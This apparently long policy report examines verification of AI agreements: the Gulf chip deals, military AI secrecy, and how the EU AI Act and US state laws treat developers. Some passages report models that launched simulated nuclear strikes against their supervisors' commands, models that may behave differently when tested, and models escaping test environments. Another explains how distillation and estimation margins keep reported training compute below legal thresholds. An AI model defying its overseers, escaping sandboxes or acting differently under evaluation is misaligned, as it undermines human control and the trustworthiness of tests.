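G42 and Humain accepted these conditions because no other supplier could easily replace Nvidia. Rival American chips need the same approvals, and no competitor yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell generation for training, according to EnterpriseAM. Disclosing how many American chips the two companies have reveals little, since the manufacturers already know. Customers' identities and detailed usage records are more sensitive.

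The location of data centres may also be sensitive. During the war in 2026, attacks damaged two of Amazon's data centre zones in the Emirates, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck an Amazon site in Bahrain because of its role in American intelligence. Large buildings are hard to hide, but a list of which ones hold the most valuable chips or public services could help an attacker choose targets. A Gulf government therefore has more reason to guard such a list than a commercial laboratory in a peaceful country.

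G42 gave up Chinese suppliers and investments to get American chips, and it may also have to give up its nationality. These losses of business and control fall outside the formula for verification exposure because they are neither leaks nor inspection costs. A comparison that counted only secrets would greatly understate what G42 gave up.

American officials monitor Emirati and Saudi use of American chips, but no Emirati or Saudi official has a known right to inspect Nvidia, Microsoft or OpenAI in return. UAE Preferred's *US G42 strike AI chip deal in boost for UAE tech sector* quotes G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, on "symmetry and trust at every layer". He was referring to the company's promise to build as much infrastructure in the United States as in the Emirates, not to mutual inspection. Microsoft also considered a "vault-within-a-vault" to isolate advanced chips and model weights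 inside G42's buildings. That would protect American models from their Gulf host, but the public terms describe no equivalent protection for a Gulf model against American monitors.

In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the Emirati ambassador presents the approval as a sign of mutual confidence. Saudi officials call Humain's Nvidia machines a sovereign asset for training national models. Neither government describes the arrangement as submission. Soliman argues that sovereignty is a matter of degree, and that the Gulf gains autonomy by becoming a part of America's computing network that Washington cannot easily do without.

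The United Arab Emirates has leverage too. It has promised $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States, and Emirati funds own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. So far this has gained it easier access to chips, but no checks on the American side.

Ownership is the harder question for G42 because it sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want control over their data, and American companies must hand over data to investigators with a warrant, wherever they store it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming an American company "would fatally compromise the core pitch" of that product.

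Washington's main concern is that chips or access to them will reach China. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* notes that earlier administrations held back for this reason. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule and wanted the commerce secretary to testify about its security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Democrats also object that Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to buy 49 per cent of a Trump family cryptocurrency company for $500 million. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Either way, outsiders have trouble telling whether a government that can grant or withdraw access at will is rewarding compliance or something else.

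### Whether it could work between equals

The bargain would be much weaker with a state that makes its own chips. If the United States refused to supply G42, the company would lose most of what it wanted to build, whereas a country that could make 80 per cent of the computing power it wanted would lose only a fifth. China already trains models on Huawei's chips and can buy some American ones. Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) reported approvals of such sales in November. If these sales come without inspections, China has even less reason to accept inspections in exchange for chips.

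Two equal powers would need a different motive to accept such conditions. Most plausibly, each would want to limit the other's AI badly enough to accept limits and inspections itself. They could still use location checks, a joint committee and arbitration in a third country, because these do not depend on one side controlling the chip supply. Secret conditions and one party's right to cancel would be much harder to adopt, since each side would need to know the rules and be able to enforce them.

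The Gulf agreements could hinder such a treaty. If OpenAI trained a large model in Abu Dhabi, a US-China agreement would have to cover the site, and China would want its own inspectors there. But Chavez expected the American licences to prohibit Chinese personnel. If they do, Washington would have to change its conditions before Chinese inspectors could enter.

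## Military and state-directed AI in the United States and China

A treaty between the United States and China would also have to deal with their armed forces and intelligence agencies, which use AI for work that neither country discloses even to its own public. Harack and colleagues assume that these institutions will use AI for sensitive purposes and that a treaty may have to govern even those uses. A closed laboratory's main concern is that an inspector will take its model or methods. A military programme must also protect its training data and what the model is used for.

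### What an inspection could give away

| Military secret | How a check could reach it | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Training images show which equipment and buildings an army wants to recognise | Move, hide or disguise them |
| Operational plans | Usage records show which region planners are simulating, and when activity rises | Prepare for an attack or strike first |
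| Intelligence sources | Training data may include intercepted calls or photographs from a particular place | Work out who or what collected them |
| Weaknesses | Test results show where a model fails, for example in fog or under jamming | Create those conditions on purpose |
| Reserve computing | Accounting for a site's hours shows how many chips stand idle | Estimate how fast the state could expand its AI work in a crisis |

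A single record can contain several of these secrets. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells a CNN report that an American special operations analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran, and American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the report. The Pentagon declined to comment and Huxiu gives conflicting dates, so the details are uncertain. If the story is roughly right, access to the log of that conversation would have shown China which ship the Americans were watching, what they suspected and how far they would act on a chatbot's answer.

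The size of an army's computing reserve is a less obvious secret. Suppose an army owns 100,000 chips of the kind used in the earlier calculations and needs only 40,000 of them in peacetime. The other 60,000 could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about five days. In a war, the army might use them to process far more images and messages, or to retrain its models when the enemy changes its equipment. A rival that knew the size of this reserve could plan around it, much as it could if it knew how many shells the army had stored.

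### A loss that money cannot repair

A company can estimate roughly how much money a leak will lose it. If a competitor steals its weights, it loses sales, and a court might award it damages. Nobody can put a price on the arrest of an informant by a rival, or on the failure of an air defence system on the first night of a war because the enemy learned what its software cannot detect. A government can pay for a replacement, but finding a new informant may take years. A rival that has discovered a weakness also has good reason to keep quiet, so the government may not know that anything needs replacing.

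Small risks add up over repeated inspections. If each inspection has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking such a secret, and a country accepts 200 inspections a year for ten years, the chance of at least one leak is about 86 per cent. A company could set money aside to cover that risk, but a government that refuses even a small chance of such a leak would not accept it, however much compensation it was offered.

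Some military secrets lose their value sooner. A chip count goes out of date as the state buys more chips, and an army can retrain a model once it knows that an enemy has a copy. Governments might therefore agree to disclose some figures after a delay, even if they would keep an intelligence source secret for decades.

### Commercial models in American defence

Much of the American military's AI comes from companies that also serve the public. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work. Defence contractors also work with such companies. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists Anduril's partnership with OpenAI, Palantir's with Microsoft and Lockheed Martin's with Meta. It also describes contractors' systems that assign tasks to drones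 and suggest to soldiers how to carry out an attack.

US defense and intelligence agencies also buy some of their computing from private companies. Since December 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract that covers work up to top secret and has a ceiling of $9 billion. The CIA has had a similar arrangement with the same four companies and IBM since 2020.

A military model may therefore begin as a commercial one. Suppose a laboratory uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a general model, and a defence agency uses another 5 × 10^23 to train a copy on secret images. Under the test rule, the laboratory would have to declare the first run. Nobody would have to declare the second, which is a twentieth of the threshold, even though it contains all the military secrets. But inspectors accounting for the site's chip-hours would still find 350,000 that needed an explanation.

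Inspectors at a commercial laboratory could unintentionally come close to military secrets, and the Pentagon might respond by keeping them out of the whole site.

### Beijing's powers over private laboratories

DeepSeek and Alibaba are private companies, but the Chinese government can direct much of what they do. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, according to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*. Chinese authorities also investigated whether several start-ups that had expanded abroad had broken export laws.

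On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls that would extend these powers. The controls cover 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Colville reports in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft would ban exports of frontier AI agents used by the military or in core government work, and would require a licence to export the most advanced models. Training with at least 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold of the test rule, is one of several ways a model could fall into the licensed group.

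The bans and licences are still a draft, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a duty to register exports of these technologies took effect immediately. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with state television said within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

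The commerce ministry says the draft export controls should prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The controls could also hinder inspections. Deploying a covered model overseas counts as an export under the draft, so a laboratory might need a licence before loading an unpublished model into a trusted cluster outside China. No licence would be available for agents that the army uses. Beijing could write an exception into a treaty, but until then a Chinese laboratory could not decide on its own to cooperate with foreign inspectors.

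Evidence of more direct control is thinner. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 commentary for Project Syndicate, Lee and Hedlin write that the government has sent officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. They say the officials came from the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, but they name no source for this account.

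In July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to advanced models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The planning agency also attended, but Reuters did not name the Cyberspace Administration as a participant. Mint reported that officials discussed whether the limits should cover both closed and open-weight models, and that the talks extended to unreleased models.

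Reuters' unnamed sources say that officials discussed restrictions with leading laboratories and that one of the two agencies took part, which supports part of the claim. They do not confirm that the Cyberspace Administration sent anyone, or that the government wanted to stop releases inside China. Lee and Hedlin may have had another source or described the same meetings loosely.

Beijing's control over its laboratories also varies over time. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the Communist Party uses technology to promote growth when it believes China is behind, and reasserts control when it feels strong. A laboratory that could speak fairly freely to inspectors in one period might not be able to in the next.

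The US government can also intervene abruptly. In June 2026, export restrictions led Anthropic to switch off two models for all users. The government has since lifted the controls on one, but Mint reports that the other, Mythos, remains available only to selected American organisations. An American company has a better chance than a Chinese one of overturning such an order in court.

### The four checks at a military programme

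To confirm that an army trained a model as claimed, the Verifier's machines would need access to the secret training data. A trusted cluster could in principle handle that data. A commercial laboratory might accept a cluster that almost certainly does not leak, but an army would risk exposing its informants if a rival had hidden something in the chips.

Checking a military model's properties is also hard because arms inspectors have usually relied on physical measurements. For example, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage, and inspectors told them apart by their neutron emissions. Help Net Security points out that a model's weights and code have no comparable physical sign of whether the model will escalate a conflict or follow a launch order it should refuse.

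Testing can supply some of the missing evidence. Help Net Security describes two studies in which researchers gave language models the role of national decision-makers. In the first, all five models escalated simulated conflicts. In the second, some of twelve newer models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Those models, which included GPT-4 and o1, are now well behind the leading ones. A bigger limitation is that the researchers tested ordinary models rather than versions an army had secretly adapted. A foreign inspector would need access to the adapted version, and its answers might reveal what the army had taught it. A model that behaves well in a test may also behave differently in use.

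For known data centres, power readings would probably suit a military best, because the meters have no access to the data. However, power use may rise during an operation, so a rival who could read the meter live might be warned of it. Delaying the readings by several months would remove most of that danger, but inspectors would then learn of a violation only months after it happened.

Unlike a company, a state can hide a data centre inside a military base and imprison an employee who talks about it. Electricity use and cooling would still reveal a very large site, but a smaller one could go unnoticed on a base that already uses a lot of power.

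A state can also use chips made domestically rather than bought from foreign manufacturers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to develop its own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thinks China is probably many years behind. Even so, inspectors looking for Chinese-made chips would need access to Chinese manufacturers' records.

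### How states might verify secret computing

Harack and colleagues believe that states could verify compliance with data centre rules even when militaries and intelligence agencies use the centres. States would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and set up a shared data centre, possibly on neutral ground, that both sides had checked. The shared centre would run computations that keep each side's information private. Harack and colleagues also advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors checking chips would have no reason to go near weapons.

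They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will easily spread a training run over many small sites. An army might then have to admit monitoring equipment to many more places.

They are much less hopeful about weapons, rating the verification of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. Weapons move around, their owners do not want rivals to examine them, and an army could change a drone's software as soon as an inspector left.

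The test rule would not cover most such weapons anyway. Training a drone's model with one billion parameters on one trillion tokens, for example, might take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP by the rough formula. An army could train more than 1,600 of these models with the computing needed for one run at the threshold. The poor outlook for verifying limits on weapons therefore does not mean that states cannot verify limits on large training runs. But an agreement on large runs would do little to control a drone that chooses its own targets.

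Help Net Security proposes that inspectors start by monitoring how much computing each country's military AI uses, somewhat as they monitor nuclear material. The two countries would first have to agree on which computing counts as military, which is hard when a commercial cloud also serves the Pentagon.

### Who can turn an inspector away

A government can refuse to admit inspectors and accept the diplomatic consequences. It can also classify a building, or insist on answering for its developers so that foreign inspectors deal only with officials. A private company has none of these powers, though it can challenge the terms in court if its government has signed an agreement and passed a law to carry it out.

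A company that does defence work may be able to benefit from the government's power to exempt secret sites from inspection. If it uses 5 per cent of a site for a defence agency, it could argue that the whole site is secret. If the government agreed, a small contract would exempt the other 95 per cent as well. A verification agreement could prevent this by requiring separate halls for military work.

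The government could also give up the company's secrets to protect its own. Negotiators who wanted to keep inspectors away from a military programme might offer them access to commercial laboratories instead. The laboratories would then be exposed to inspection in return for promises that the rival made to the state.

However, a government can answer for its developers convincingly only if it knows what they are doing. Lee and Hedlin point out that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal body for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. The Chinese government has broad authority, but that authority is divided among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the most experienced people work at private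 research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models. Foreign inspectors would therefore have reason to doubt even sincere assurances from either government.

### Whether exemption makes it easy for state programmes

A military exemption would reduce a programme's verification exposure to zero, including the compliance cost, but state-backed developers may not easily get one. The European Union excludes purely military systems from its AI Act, and it did not need a rival's consent to do that. The United States and China would need each other's consent to include such an exemption in an agreement between them.

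Suppose the United States and China each have a million chips and exempt from inspection the tenth that their armed forces use. Each country's 100,000 exempt chips would provide 876 million chip-hours a year, enough for about 125 runs at the threshold. A government could move any forbidden run to those chips, and inspectors would find no violations at its commercial laboratories. If one country sought this exemption, the other would probably refuse the agreement or demand the same terms. If both were exempt, inspections would burden commercial laboratories in both countries without limiting either military.

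An agreement could instead cap the amount of computing that stays uninspected, whoever uses it. Seven hundred chips provide about 6.1 million chip-hours a year, which is too few to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run. A military would want far more chips than that. If the threshold were 10^27 FLOP, the cap could rise to 70,000 chips, which a military might accept, but this would also exempt much larger commercial models from inspection. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody had more chips elsewhere.

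Also, not every state-backed developer can claim an exemption from verification. A public university cannot classify its laboratory, and the Gulf developers accepted American monitoring because they needed the chips. DeepSeek might be only partly exempt, since Beijing could keep foreign inspectors away while tightening its own control over what the company exports.

The governments that can easily keep their military AI programmes out of verification are therefore mainly those that can do without the agreement. A government that badly wants to limit its rival's AI may have to open some of its own to verification.

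### The US-China dialogue in December 2026

Nothing the United States and China have announced would let either country inspect the other's developers. They held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit that followed, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue, set up the channel for AI incidents, and speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

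The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this understanding.

It would also be very difficult to verify, because a log can show that an officer approved a strike but not whether the officer had time to disagree. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it act faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

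The two sides set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether that round took place or what it achieved. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Officials can exchange such practices without showing each other a model.

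The topics that Chinese sources suggested did not include inspection either. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with Chinese state television, listed common categories of risk, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider role for other countries. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system, and an agreement on those duties would at least give the two governments something to verify.

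EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng, who lead the dialogue, do not command military forces. The two militaries hold separate talks, including a meeting on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and one on maritime safety in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). These talks aim to prevent misunderstandings and dangerous encounters. Neither the dialogue nor the military talks are known to cover access to military data centres.

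Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in America's lead makes it easier for him to allow discussions of AI, but he called an arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

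## How European and American rules treat each kind of developer

Some governments already make AI developers disclose information about the models they sell or publish, though no treaty obliges developers to admit foreign inspectors. The broadest disclosure law is the European Union's AI Act, which has the same 10^25 FLOP threshold as the test rule, with exceptions for open-source developers and armed forces. California and New York have narrower laws, and in September 2026 six American companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump.

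These are all domestic rules. The authorities that enforce them answer to their own courts and can act only where a developer does business on their territory. A treaty inspector would work for another state or an international body, and a developer could not avoid inspection by leaving a market. Even so, an American laboratory that sells in Europe now faces a foreign authority with the legal power to examine its model.

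### What the AI Act requires

The Act calls a model "general-purpose" if it can competently do many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for such models through its AI Office. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can write, speak, or make pictures or videos from text. Only the EU's highest court can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

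The European Commission's *Article 53* text lists four duties for a developer that puts such a model on the European market. The developer must document how it trained and tested the model and give the documents to the AI Office on request. It must tell companies that build products on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The documentation must state how much computing the training took, which makes it the Act's closest equivalent to the declaration under the test rule.

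The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk that could significantly affect the whole European market. Its developer must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The developer can contest this classification, and the Commission can extend it to a model trained with less computing.

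These duties apply to models that reach the market, so a laboratory that trained a very large model and used it only for its own research might owe the Commission nothing. It would still have to declare the training run under the test rule.

Foreign developers have the same duties under the Act as European ones. If a French company builds a Chinese model into software it sells in France, the Chinese developer has to comply with the Act unless it has clearly ruled out European use of its model. In that case, the duties pass to the French company, which may know very little about how the model was made.

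### The open-source exemption

Article 53(2) exempts some open-source developers from preparing technical documentation and from providing information to companies that build on the model. Those based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content because, as *Recital 104* explains, publishing a model, as DeepSeek did with V4, does not necessarily reveal much about the data behind it.

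To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model free of charge. The European Commission's guidelines rule out licences that allow only research, or that require extra permission once a product has a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get such permission. A developer may sell optional services alongside the model, and may charge for access to its own copy as long as others can download the weights and run them elsewhere.

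The exemption does little for the most open projects. The Swiss team behind Apertus, for example, could assemble most of the technical documentation from files it has already published. A developer that publishes its weights but keeps its training methods private benefits more, because it does not have to describe those methods to the AI Office, even though the weights reveal little about them.

An open-source developer loses the exemption if its model poses systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B is far above the threshold for systemic risk, so Meta could not claim the exemption even under a different licence. Because Meta released that model before August 2025, it has until August 2027 to comply.

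### Which operations count

DeepSeek-V3 is at roughly a third of the threshold, but V4-Pro is so close to it that the Commission's counting rules could determine whether the stricter duties apply.

Under the guidelines, developers must count all computing that contributed to a model's capabilities, including computing used to write private training text, even text they later threw away. They must count 8-bit operations the same as 16-bit ones. They may leave out failed experiments, safety tests and the training of any "parent" model whose skills they transferred by distillation. DeepSeek could therefore leave out the training of the specialist models it combined into V4-Pro, if its method of combining them counts as distillation.

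Developers may also use any method of estimation they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent. If a developer reported 9.7 × 10^24, the rough figure for V4-Pro, the true total could therefore be anywhere from about 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25. A developer in this range could honestly report a total below the threshold when the true total was above it.

A developer could also use the distillation rule to stay well below the threshold. Suppose it trains a parent model with 200 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and never releases it. The parent then generates two trillion tokens of training text for a smaller model, which takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. Training the smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens takes another 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The total counted for the smaller model, which the developer releases,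 is 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold. The test rule would cover the parent's training run, because it applies whether or not the developer releases the model.

The guidelines normally treat people who alter a published model as developers of a new model, subject to the Act, only if their changes use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so someone who removed its safeguards with a thousandth of that amount would not take on a model developer's duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach the threshold at present.

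### The military exclusion

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems put on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The exclusion applies regardless of who does the work, so it covers private contractors as well as defence ministries.

The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on who owns it or where it runs. If an American laboratory sells a model to the public and sells an army a version adapted only for targeting, the Act still applies to the public model, and the defence contract does not exempt the rest of the laboratory's business. This makes the exclusion harder to abuse than a treaty exemption for whole buildings would be.

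But it can be hard to tell which uses qualify for the exclusion. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security, which is excluded, is difficult to separate from public security. A system that searches phone records for terrorists might later help the police look for burglars. It would then no longer be used exclusively for national security, but an outside authority might never hear of the change.

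### The Code of Practice

A Code of Practice drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk.

Signatories promise in that chapter to protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them. They don't have to do this for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. Both limits make sense, since preventing theft achieves little once those weights, or a more capable model's, are public. They also mean an open-weight developer's security costs for a model largely end when it releases the weights, whereas a closed developer has to keep paying as long as it keeps the model. If DeepSeek published a stronger model,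 European and American companies with weaker closed models could also relax their security under the Code.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Microsoft has also signed. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

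Meta still has to obey the Act, but refusing to sign the Code may make compliance more work. The European Commission expects developers that have not signed to report what they do instead, for example by comparing their measures with the Code point by point. They may also receive more requests for information and model access, so two developers with identical models may reveal different amounts if only one has signed. The Commission can also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

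### The Commission's powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92* text, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's information is insufficient or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint outside experts and ask for source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission can require access to the weights and to the machines that host the model, and can ask for everything the developer's own employees can see. Anthropic does not show METR's embedded team its architecture,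 but it probably could not refuse to show the Commission if an evaluation required it.

The Commission may also require a developer to switch off software that records what the evaluators do. This prevents the developer from learning the test questions and training the model to pass. But it also makes it harder for the developer to notice if an evaluator copies something, which may make a leak more likely.

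Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential and to request only the information it strictly needs. Outside experts must accept the same duty and prove that they can protect the information. The article also allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements, so a developer may have to trust people it never deals with directly.

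A developer that wants the Commission to keep a document confidential may have to justify each claim of confidentiality and provide a redacted version describing each removed passage. If it doesn't, the Commission may assume that nothing in the document is confidential. In the exposure formula, this procedure lowers the chance of a leak but raises the compliance cost. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns of the opposite danger, that companies use trade secrecy claims to make enforcement harder.

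These powers cover some of the four checks better than others. Evaluating a model is very close to checking that it has the required properties. With source code, weights and documentation, the Commission could also learn a lot about how a developer made a model, although the regulation does not describe partial re-execution on trusted machines. The Commission has no general power to account for every chip-hour in a data centre or to search for hidden data centres. It can access the machines that host a model under evaluation, but the machines next to them may be doing other work.

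Withdrawing a model has little effect once its weights are public. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, but the Commission needs preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the law. It also has to know about the model before the weights are online.

### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal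 talks with the AI Office.

The Commission did not name the companies at first. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, and that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests for information (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). It is unclear whether the Chinese companies will answer fully, since a company with no office or property in Europe may have little reason to fear a European fine.

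The AI Office was still studying the first replies when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many times their models had escaped from test environments, which models had escaped, and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

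Even with a duty to report incidents, the Commission evidently cannot know how many there have been, because it has to rely on developers' own monitoring. METR's team faced the same weakness when it worked from OpenAI's records. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments in which it can test advanced models itself. These should make it less dependent on developers' claims about what a model can do, but they will not reveal incidents inside a company.

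The AI Office may not have enough staff to use all its powers. Christoph writes that the unit supervising models with systemic risk is small, and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With too few specialists, it may concentrate on a handful of famous companies and leave the others mostly to their own judgement.

### California, New York and Illinois

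California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. On the chips used in the earlier calculations, a training run at California's threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million at $2 an hour. These companies must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

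The law requires more of companies whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. They may remove trade secrets from the published documents, but must state what kind of information they removed and keep the complete version for five years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's law closely, including the thresholds of 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in revenue, but the act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also uses computing and revenue thresholds, and differs from California's law mainly in requiring independent audits.

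California's law has no open-source exemption, because its thresholds already exclude smaller open developers. The computing threshold is 10^26 training operations. DeepSeek's V4-Pro used about a tenth of that, Apertus about a sixteenth and OLMo 3 about an eightieth. If DeepSeek trained a model above the threshold and made it available in California, the law could apply, but California has even fewer means than the EU to make a company in Hangzhou comply.

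California and New York both set their thresholds at 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, which simplifies compliance for companies that do business in both states but lets a developer just below the thresholds escape both laws' strictest duties. Neither state sends inspectors to count chips or repeat a training run. Their laws mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents, which is easier than proving how they trained a model.

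### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of these measures. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

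Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign the accord. Both companies had signed the European Code of Practice, so this does not show that they reject outside evaluation in general. As cloud companies, they would have had little to add, because the accord covers companies that train and deploy models and has no provision for monitoring customers' chips.

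The signatories agreed on their first deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, attended in xAI's place. The signatories have until 31 December to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet, CNA reports.

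The accord sets dates for auditors to start work but doesn't specify what companies must show them. It also doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or set a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One company could let its auditor read source code while another provided a slide presentation, and both could claim to have kept their promise.

### Who has to comply

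| Developer | EU AI Act | California and New York | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratory | Covered, with the stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP | Full duties above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic have signed |
| Large open-weight developer | Covered, with no exemption above 10^25 FLOP | Same thresholds as for closed laboratories | Meta, Google and Nvidia, which publish some weights, have signed |
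| Small open-weight developer | Exempt from documentation if the licence qualifies; copyright policy and data summary remain | Below the thresholds | Not a party |
| Hyperscaler | Covered for its own models, not for counting customers' chip-hours | Covered for its own models above the thresholds | Google has signed; Amazon and Microsoft have not |
| Foreign developer | Covered if its model reaches the European market; hard to enforce without assets in Europe | Covered in principle above the thresholds; hard to enforce | No foreign company has signed |
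| Military programme | Systems used only for military purposes are excluded | Beyond practical reach, since a state cannot inspect the federal armed forces | Not a party |

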